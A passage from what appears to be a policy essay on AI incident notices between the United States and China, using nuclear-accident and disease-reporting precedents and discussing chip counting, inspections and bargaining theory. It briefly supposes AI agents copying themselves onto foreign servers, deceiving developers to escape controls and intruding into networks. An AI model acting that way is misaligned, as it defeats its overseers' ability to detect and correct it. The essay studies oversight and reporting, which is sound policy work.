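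But a notice agreement can last because it requires very little, and the lists' long record is only weak evidence that they prevent attacks. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* finds that both countries have complied with the 1988 agreement in peace and conflict, and argues that it balances reassurance with deterrence. The two countries might have avoided attacking each other's reactors anyway, for fear of fallout or retaliation. In May 2025, India did strike air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

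The United States and China could make their own routine exchange more useful by including information that would help in an accident. Every January, for instance, they could exchange the names of duty officers and the network addresses that their AI companies use to test agents. Companies might object that hackers would want the list, so it would have to be short and confidential.

An accident notice lacks the lists' advantages because only one side has to send it, nobody can schedule it, and it exposes a failure that the sender might still hope to hide. One remedy is to ask for less in the first message. On the evening of 9 March 2022, India could have said only that the missile was Indian, that nobody had ordered the launch, that it carried no warhead and that no more were coming. Waiting to give a cause would have spared India the later correction.

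Reporting a mistake would still carry personal risk even if the message were shorter. India dismissed the officers responsible for the launch, and the first people to know about such an accident are often those who could lose their jobs over it. Engineers who lose control of an AI agent would be in a similar position, so someone outside their team, with access to the same monitoring data, should be responsible for alerting the government.

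## The duty to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Most governments have a binding duty to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks that could spread to other countries. Both resemble an AI accident that starts in one country and spreads to others, and both give the government that must report strong reasons to delay. None of the events described here came close to causing a war, so they are better evidence of whether governments report than of whether reporting prevents escalation.

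### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat the next day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*, but Moscow announced nothing.

Sweden found out about the Chernobyl accident by chance. On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant went off as employees left after crossing open ground. Staff found nothing unusual inside the reactor buildings. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that at 12:15 pm the country's defence research institute, which had heard only of a presumed leak at Forsmark, analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident, and that morning's air had come from the western Soviet Union. By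 about 1 pm the defence institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

Sweden could do this quickly because it already had the equipment. The defence institute used air samplers to check that countries obeyed nuclear test bans, and a separate network of 25 radiation gauges dated from the weapons tests of around 1960. Some of those gauges had registered a rise on 27 April, but the authorities began collecting their readings systematically only after the alarm at Forsmark.

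Time reported that Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had gone wrong. At 9 pm a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement. He named the power station and said that an accident had damaged a reactor, but did not give the date or mention radiation. Mikhail Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, and accused the West of exaggerating.

The Soviet leadership had met before the statement, so it might soon have announced something even without Swedish pressure. But its denials that afternoon make it unlikely that it was about to warn Sweden. It did not warn its allies properly either. Staff at a Polish weather station discovered the contamination for themselves on 28 April, according to Polskie Radio, and the Polish government then waited many hours to tell the public. So hostility to the West can't be the main explanation for the silence.

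A prompt notice on 26 April would have given Sweden about a day's warning before the first contaminated air arrived. The warning would have been useful but not decisive, because Sweden kept cows off contaminated grass even without it, and radioactive iodine in milk from its dairies stayed well below the limit.

### The 1986 convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to notify each other of every long-range missile launch until 1988, more than 30 years after the first test of such a missile.

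The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents that release or are likely to release radioactive material, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It applies to reactors "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, and several uses of radioactive materials. A government must report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as at its own plants. An AI agreement would also need to cover private companies.

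The government must send the first message "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, stating the nature, time and location of the accident. It must promptly follow with further details, including the known or assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the radioactive release, the weather, and any measures to protect people. It has to supply only what it knows at the time, but it must keep the information up to date. It must also answer questions from affected countries as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep a contact point available at all hours. Most proposals for AI notices include no duty to answer questions.

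The convention's list does not include nuclear weapons, and governments "may" report accidents outside the list but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers have all said that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily, but such a promise is less reliable when a government has more to hide.

The convention also lets the government of the country that had the accident judge whether the release could matter abroad, and it gives no one the right to inspect the site. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of both when it joins.

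### Ruthenium in 2017 and Nyonoksa in 2019

In late September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. They found no other artificial radioactive substances with it, which ruled out a reactor accident and suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses used fuel or makes radioactive sources. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, noted in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA that it was responsible, "as required by the 1986 convention".

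Evidence pointed to Russia as the source of the 2017 ruthenium-106 release. Simulations by European regulators placed the release between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. Russia's weather service measured 986 times the normal level at the site of Mayak, a reprocessing complex in the southern Urals. But a commission that included Mayak's owner, the state company Rosatom, denied that the plant was the source, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Is the Source of Radioactive Cloud Over Europe* (2017). A Russian nuclear safety official argued that a leak at Mayak would have raised levels around the plant to hundreds of thousands of times the norm.

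A Russian institute then set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 without agreeing on the source of the ruthenium. European regulators asked to take measurements on site but got no positive answer. By 2019, researchers had gathered more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

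The best evidence came a year later, from an air filter in Vienna. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) measured the proportions of stable ruthenium isotopes, which vary with the type of fuel and how long it spent in a reactor. The proportions matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. The researchers concluded that the release most likely came from Mayak and that a link to weapons production was unlikely. If they are right, Moscow could have reassured other governments in the first week that the release did not appear to come from weapons production.

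It is less certain that Russia broke the convention. The French regulator evidently thought that somebody had a duty to report, but it also found no danger to health in France or other European countries. A government could argue that such a release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad. Russia did not make this argument, which would have meant admitting to a release.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The company said two days later that the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile.

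Russia hosts seven radiation stations in an international network for detecting nuclear tests. Some stopped sending data two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two were still transmitting. Russian officials told the network's operators that the stations had communication problems. But the two that kept working, in Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were not near the path of the particles, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Anne Pellegrino, a researcher quoted by the German broadcaster DW, suggested that Russia wanted to keep others from learning about a release. Her explanation is more convincing than coincidence, though unproven. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary".

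When the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. This argument is weak if the missile carried a reactor, since the convention covers "any nuclear reactor", not only peaceful ones. Russia's claim that radiation in the region was back to normal was a better argument, because an accident with no significant effect abroad would not trigger the duty. But foreign governments would have found that claim easier to believe if the stations had stayed on.

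A monitoring station on a rival's territory is only partly an outside check. Russia could cut off the data from stations on its territory, but it could not hide that it had done so. An AI company could also withhold its activity logs, and outsiders might not notice that they were missing.

### The International Health Regulations

SARS, a severe lung infection that killed almost 800 people worldwide, appeared in southern China in November 2002. International rules then required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard rumours about the outbreak before China sent it an official report in February 2003. That April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the health ministry admitted. The government then dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

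In 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations to cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. Officials mainly ask four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify WHO. This test can cover a disease that nobody has named yet. A similar test would suit AI, because the next serious accident may not resemble earlier ones.

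Each country must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Because the 24 hours start only when the assessment is finished, a government can delay notifying WHO by continuing to assess, without missing the 24-hour deadline. Even an open government may add a step. Under UKHSA's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain sends its notice after the health ministry has signed it off.

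The regulations also let WHO act on unofficial reports. It can ask a government to verify one, and the government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours. WHO used this power in the first days of COVID-19. According to its chronology, its staff learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority and from an online disease alert. They asked China for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

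The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reviewed those weeks. Its January 2021 report found that "local and national health authorities in China" could have applied public health measures more forcefully in early 2020, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The panel also criticised WHO for raising the alarm late, and found that other countries should have moved to contain the virus at once. The Journal (2021), an Irish news site, quotes the panel's conclusion that "a largely hidden epidemic contributed to the global spread". Some of the epidemic was hidden because nobody had yet tested for it, so even an honest government would have reported too few cases.

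After the pandemic, several governments tried to limit how long officials could take to assess an event before the 24-hour deadline for reporting it starts. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed that officials assess an event within 48 hours of the national contact office receiving the information (WHO, 2023). Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar. The final amendments left the 48-hour deadline out of the article on notification.

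The amendments took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025 and gave WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries. The United States had rejected them that July. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the amended text, which makes some duties slightly firmer. A government that lacks enough information to complete an assessment "should" now keep WHO informed, whereas the earlier wording was "may". If a government refuses WHO's help, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries when the risk is great enough. A new committee will oversee the regulations in a "non-punitive" way.

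*The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) says that the changes emphasise fairness and solidarity more than detection and warning. For example, WHO must now work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines in an emergency. This could still improve reporting a little, since a government has more reason to admit an outbreak if it expects help.

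### The incentive to conceal

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that timely reporting depends on a country's ability to detect an outbreak and its willingness to tell others. Governments can be unwilling because reporting an outbreak can harm their country immediately. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for its skill in identifying the variant. Under the health regulations, countries should avoid unnecessary restrictions, but in a crisis few refrain from restricting travel. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed travel restrictions over COVID-19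 by 23 March 2020.

Suppose a government can either report a nuclear accident or disease outbreak or hide it. Let R be its loss from reporting, P the extra penalty for having hidden the event, and p the chance that the truth comes out anyway. Its expected loss from hiding the event is p × (R + P), so a government that cares only about these losses will report if p is greater than R / (R + P). If the extra penalty equals the loss from reporting, it will report once exposure is more likely than not. If there is no extra penalty, it has no reason to report until exposure is certain.

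The model leaves out the harm that delay does at home, which is often the best reason to be honest, but it fits the nuclear cases fairly well. On the morning of 28 April 1986, Soviet leaders could still hope to control the news. By evening the Swedes had measurements and a list of likely sites, so there was little to gain from denial. In 2017 foreign detection was even better, but for years nobody could prove exactly where the ruthenium came from, and Russia faced almost no additional consequences for denying it. Detection changes a government's decision only if it identifies the source and other countries then penalize concealment.

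Local officials have a stronger incentive than national governments to conceal an accident. They may lose their jobs over it, while the penalty for concealment falls mainly on the country, perhaps years later. On the first day of the Chernobyl accident, the plant's director sent his superiors radiation readings far below the true level. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. China's anti-corruption body, the National Supervisory Commission, investigated and found the reprimand improper.

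A national government can therefore unintentionally break its promise to other countries because it does not know what has happened. Severely punishing people for having an accident, rather than for hiding one, makes this more likely.

### An AI company and its government

A company will usually learn of an AI incident before its government does. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has copied itself onto rented servers abroad. Its executives expect to lose $100 million in business if they disclose this, and $300 million if outsiders expose it first. They think exposure is only 20 per cent likely, so the expected cost of silence is $60 million, and on purely financial grounds they say nothing. Washington then doesn't know about the incident and cannot notify Beijing, even if it sincerely promised to.

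The government can change this calculation with reporting laws, which raise the penalty for silence. It can also keep reports confidential, which reduces the cost of making them. If that cost fell below $60 million, the executives would have a financial reason to come forward. Similarly, WHO generally does not share a country's notice with other governments until WHO has declared an emergency. Better detection would also work, since the executives would report if they thought the chance of exposure was above one in three.

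Detection is the hardest of these to arrange. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and other countries detected it with radiation monitors they already had, but most AI accidents have no equivalent monitor. If a model deceives its testers, or a thief copies its weights but doesn't use them yet, there may be no sign of it outside the company. Outsiders have a better chance when an AI agent attacks someone else's computers, because the victim or a hosting company may notice the traffic. Even then, the records may not show whether a person or an AI system was responsible, let alone whether anyone intended the attack. The ruthenium researchers could distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material using a filter in Vienna, but investigators of an AI incident would probably need the developer's own logs.

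The US-China channel could make better use of what victims see if it gave each government a right to ask questions, like the one WHO has. A Chinese power company that found an unknown AI agent on its network could pass the details to Beijing, which would ask Washington whether any American company recognised it. Washington would have to acknowledge the question within an hour or two and pass it to the companies. Executives hoping to keep the accident quiet would then know that someone had found the agent, much as Soviet leaders did on 28 April. This would not help with a stolen model that nobody had used yet, because Beijing would have nothing to ask about.

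## What each government could know and check about AI developments

Washington and Beijing can only tell each other what their own companies and agencies have told them. American state laws do not require companies to report most AI incidents, and China's rules require faster reporting but mainly cover damage to computer networks. Each government can probably also find most of the other's large data centres on its own, but neither can reliably tell from outside what the chips in them are computing.

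### What developers must report at home

Two American states have passed laws on reporting AI incidents: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). China has had rules for generative AI services, such as chatbots, since 2023 and national deadlines for reporting network incidents since November 2025.

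| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases |
| New York | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
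| China, network incidents | A serious incident affecting the company's network | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |
| China, generative AI | Illegal content | No fixed number of hours | The responsible regulators |

The definition of an incident matters more than the American deadlines, and it is nearly the same in both states. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this,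 if the deception makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

OpenAI's agents took private data from Hugging Face in July but hurt nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident to California unless the agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes. In the hypothetical theft for which Washington drafted a notice to Beijing, the company would not have to report until somebody was hurt, and by then the stolen weights might have been circulating for weeks.

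A report may also never reach the federal government. California's officials are allowed but not required to pass one on, and must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. New York's office has similar discretion. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The executives in the previous section's example expected silence to cost them $60 million on average and disclosure $100 million. Adding a $3 million fine if they were exposed would raise the average cost of silence to only $60.6 million.

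Some less prominent provisions would suit an incident channel better. New York requires large developers to name three contacts who answer government inquiries, so an American official with a question from Beijing would know whom to call. California's portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a hosting company that noticed a strange AI agent could report it there.

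The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary promises. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). It encourages them to give the government access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Through this access, Washington could learn a month ahead what the next model like Mythos can do, but not whether there had been an accident with a model that a company was still testing internally. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration was not publishing its rules for reviewing models. Beijing therefore has little idea what Washington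 is likely to know.

In September six companies signed a White House accord that *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor may find an incident that executives have kept quiet, but perhaps months later, and would normally report it to the company rather than the government.

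The federal government may have gone further than the states by requiring incident reports from all AI companies. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an aggregator's summary of other coverage, reports that the administration imposed this rule on 9 October, with unclear penalties. If so, federal officials could learn much more than they would through the state laws. But an aggregator's summary is thin evidence for such a large change, and in December Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding".

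China's network rules are better suited to getting reports from victims of cyberattacks than from developers whose AI carries them out. A Chinese grid operator that finds an intruder must report it within an hour, and for the most serious incidents its regulator must alert the national authorities within half an hour. But a Chinese company whose agent is attacking computers abroad may have had no incident on its own network to report. The 2023 rules would not help much. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes their reporting duty as covering "illegal content", which mostly concerns what a chatbot writes. The national emergency plan lists AI security incidents, but it mainly organises the official response.

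Under these rules, if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might hear of it within hours, possibly before the company had told Washington.

Companies keep private most of the other facts a rival would want. The American state laws do not require notice of a training run, and a developer has to publish a report on a frontier model only when releasing it. China's pre-release security assessments also come long after training has begun. Companies usually do not disclose harmless escapes, alarming test results or the logs that would explain them.

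A company is less likely to report a near miss to an agency that can fine it. Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely works well both for helping an industry learn from its mistakes and for punishing them, and that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different kinds of employee. A government that wants to be able to warn a foreign rival early could likewise accept confidential reports of near misses without fining anyone who reports promptly.

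The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned at a workshop in May against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, according to its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That is a fair objection to demanding a full explanation within a day, but a weaker one to requiring a short first message, since both states let developers amend their reports.

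### Whether a notice is true and what silence means

A government that receives a notice can start checking whether it is true, for example by looking up a network address or comparing a date with what its own analysts have seen. If no notice comes, it has nothing to examine. There may have been nothing to report, a company may have hidden something from the other government, or that government may have decided not to share what it knew.

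How much American officials can learn from China's silence depends on how reliably China reports dangerous training runs, meaning those the officials would regard as a threat if they knew of them. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that such a run is under way. In 1,000 such situations, there would be 50 dangerous runs. If China reports 30 per cent of them and makes no false reports, it sends 15 notices. That leaves 985 cases without a notice, of which 35 contain a dangerous run. Officials who receive no notice should therefore lower their estimate from 5 per cent to about 3.6 per cent, which should hardly change anyone's plans. If China reports 95 per cent of such runs, they should lower it to about 0.3 per cent.

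In general, if p is the initial chance of a dangerous run and r is the share of dangerous runs that the other side reports, the chance of a dangerous run when the other side reports nothing is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr). Silence is reassuring here because officials have seen nothing alarming. In the earlier example of the Chinese grid, there had already been an intrusion, so the lack of an explanation made it look worse.

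Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, if there was a 5 per cent chance that an event had happened, the absence of a report would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. But pilots usually have no reason to hide bird strikes, and air traffic staff and others report them too. A secret training run has far fewer witnesses, and most of them work for the organisation that wants to hide it.

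The average reporting rate can also mislead. Suppose 40 of the 50 dangerous runs are commercial and China reports 95 per cent of those, but the other ten are secret military projects that it never reports. Twelve dangerous runs would then go unreported among 962 silent cases. The chance of a dangerous run in a silent case would be only about 1.2 per cent, but ten of those twelve runs would be military. A notice rule would settle most worries about commercial runs but do almost nothing about secret military projects, which are the most serious concern.

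Independent monitoring can make up for poor reporting. If China reported only 30 per cent of dangerous runs but American monitoring caught 60 per cent of the others, 14 dangerous runs would escape notice instead of 35. The chance that a run was dangerous when neither reporting nor monitoring had flagged it would fall to about 1.5 per cent. Monitoring would probably also raise the reporting rate.

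### Counting chips and watching data centres

Governments could start with chips, because only a few companies can make the best ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. A good count would put an upper limit on how much training a country could be doing in secret.

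The available chip counts are not that accurate. Manufacturers know what they sell, but buyers resell chips and smugglers move them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. By the draft treaty's figures, 100,000 Nvidia H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, in under two weeks. The gap between the low and high estimates could therefore include enough chips for a frontier training run, and neither estimate covers the chips China makes itself.

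Satellites can help find where the chips went. A cluster of 100,000 H100s and its cooling equipment use roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city, so the site needs substations and rows of cooling units that are visible from above. Independent researchers already use commercial satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of American data centres, and intelligence agencies have better images. Satellite imagery is the most mature way to monitor a rival's AI industry without its help. But images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer could split a training run among several ordinary-looking sites.

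Power readings might sometimes show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power demand can swing sharply from second to second. Demand is smoother at a site serving many customers. But the swings strain the grid, so operators have begun to even them out with software and batteries, which also removes the signal. A foreign government would also need detailed readings from the utility or the data centre, which it is unlikely to get by asking.

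### Records of what chips have done

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a more direct check in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it was training, and the developer would log the data and settings for the whole run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then repeat short parts of the logged training to see whether they produced matching weights. If a developer had hidden a large run, its chips would hold fingerprints that matched nothing in its logs.

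Such a record could show how large a run was and roughly what kind of training took place. Some chips on sale can already do part of this by signing a statement about the software they are running. But the complete system is still a research proposal, and the United States and China have no arrangement for exchanging such records. The system would also miss any chips the inspectors did not know about.

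Mistrust of the hardware is at least as serious a problem. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold to China, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing would presumably be even more suspicious of an American chip that recorded its computations for foreign inspectors, and Washington would not rely on records from a Chinese chip.

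### Inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, check how fast the links between them are and copy records before anyone altered them. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year, so rivals can agree to inspections of very sensitive sites. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement for data centres. Regular visits would work best for large equipment that is hard to move. A trillion-parameter model can fit on one large hard drive, so an inspector might miss a stolen copy.

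People inside a company may know things that no instrument can detect, such as that a "commercial" run has a military customer. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. New York left whistleblower protections out of its final AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

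These protections help Washington learn about American companies. They do not cover an American who reports to Beijing, and a Chinese engineer who reported to Washington could face espionage charges. The draft treaty includes interviews and whistleblowers among its checks, but both governments would first have to promise not to punish people for talking to foreigners about AI, which neither seems likely to do soon.

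Both countries are good at spying, and neither needs the other's permission to do it. An intercepted message or a human source could reveal a secret project, a new algorithm or the purpose of a run, none of which can be learned by counting chips. But governments rarely show a rival how they know something, so intelligence seldom settles a dispute between them. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in the false report about the Chinese ship, which would have looked to its readers like independent evidence.

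### What counting hardware misses

The most dangerous development may need little new hardware, so all the checks on chips and buildings could miss it. A thief who copies a model's weights does not have to train it. Anyone who downloads a powerful model can change its behaviour with a little more training.

Better algorithms also make old thresholds less useful. The draft treaty estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were near-frontier models, yet each used at least 20 times less computing power than the threshold in the California and New York laws. The draft would require approval and monitoring starting at 10²² operations, but a threshold that low would cover many more developers and make small violations harder to find.

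The paper acknowledges that advances in AI could make its proposed scheme less effective. For a notice rule, this means chip and power data are good evidence that a rival has the capacity for an enormous training run, but weak evidence that it has made no alarming progress.

### When proof exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to agree on checks that would benefit both. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the other side learns where that state is weak and how to attack it. Sometimes no level of access is both convincing and safe, so the rivals keep arming even though a deal would be cheaper for both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

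They also examine Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of his banned weapons, but proving it meant letting inspectors into places connected with his security. Press reports in 1999 revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. His fear that access would help his enemies was reasonable, but obstructing the inspectors made him look guilty.

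AI developers would face the same problem. To prove that a training run was commercial, an American company might have to show Chinese inspectors its training data, code and customer information, which are the secrets that give it a lead. The draft treaty lists leaks of sensitive information through verification as one of its drawbacks.

Sun (2026), a Chinese expert, also writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust make openness about nuclear and other strategic capabilities hard to achieve soon. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, including the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. That approach favours incident notices over advance notice of frontier training runs.

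Engineers can reduce the trade-off a little. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international specialists developed equipment to measure nuclear material and show only whether it met an agreed standard, without revealing a weapon's design. A sealed computer could similarly repeat part of an AI training run and show only whether the log was accurate. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and the United States and Russia never put the nuclear equipment into routine use.

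### Whether a voluntary notice needs less verification

Supporters of a notice rule can reply that it requires much less proof than a limit on AI would. A country that obeys a limit may fall behind a rival that cheats, so it needs to be confident that the rival is obeying too. Receiving a notice doesn't require a country to give up anything, and it can ignore any notice it doesn't believe.

This reply works well for incidents. In the earlier example of the Chinese grid, an unproven notice lowered the chance of a hostile operation from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. At 20 per cent, Beijing should wait unless failing to answer a real attack would do more than four times as much harm as retaliating against an innocent country. After the notice, it would have to do more than 12 times as much harm. An unverified message can therefore justify waiting a few hours.

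A voluntary notice works less well when a government has to give something up to act on it. If Beijing took its grid operators off alert or cancelled a military response because of a false notice, the damage could be as great as from a broken treaty. The amount of proof a government needs, even for a voluntary notice, depends on what it would do differently if it believed the notice.

The reply does not work at all when a government reports nothing. Suppose American officials are considering a crash programme because they fear a secret Chinese one, but decide against it because Beijing has reported nothing alarming. They have then limited their own behaviour in return for a promise they cannot check. To rely on that promise, they would need about as much verification as a formal limit requires. Beijing could also send accurate notices about 50 commercial runs to make its silence about a secret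 run more believable.

India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities despite reported omissions and no inspections, probably because neither government relied on the lists to find the other's secret sites. Washington and Beijing could likewise treat AI notices as information to check against their own.

Fairly modest checks would be enough for incident notices. Each government could require its developers to preserve the logs of any agent that enters a foreign network. Engineers from both countries could then examine an edited extract. Timestamps, network addresses and the agent's instructions could show whether the accident happened as the notice described, without revealing the model itself.

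## Whether notice calms a rival or alarms it

A truthful notice can prevent an attack by correcting a rival's mistaken fear, but it can also give a calm rival a good reason to attack. The effect depends on what the rival already believes and on whether the notice is about an accident or a coming gain in power.

Officials often assume that openness is calming. Lonergan quotes Bessent defending the AI channel as a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. That argument is good if the main danger is misunderstanding, but much weaker if one side understands the other correctly and fears what it sees.

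### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

War brings losses to both sides, so two rivals who could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

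In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that two main obstacles could stop rational leaders from finding such a split, private information and promises that neither side can trust.

Leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to exaggerate both. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Many Russians thought little of the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. In such cases, states face what Powell (2006) calls a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer makes war less likely but gives more away.

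A believable notice can help with private information, for instance by showing Beijing that a suspected military project is commercial. But Washington would face Japan's difficulty if it had to prove that a model could break into Chinese networks, because the most convincing proof would show Chinese engineers which flaws to repair.

Broken promises are a different problem, because they can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. A country that is about to become much stronger might promise not to exploit its strength, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, the declining country attacks when

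δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

p₁ is the rising country's chance of winning a war today, and p₂ is its chance later. c is the damage the declining country would suffer in a war, and δ is the weight that country gives to next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9 and the rising country's chance goes from 50 to 60 per cent, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01c. War is then rational for the declining country unless the damage exceeds four years' worth of everything in dispute. That would be heavy damage for a border war, but a nuclear war would do far more.

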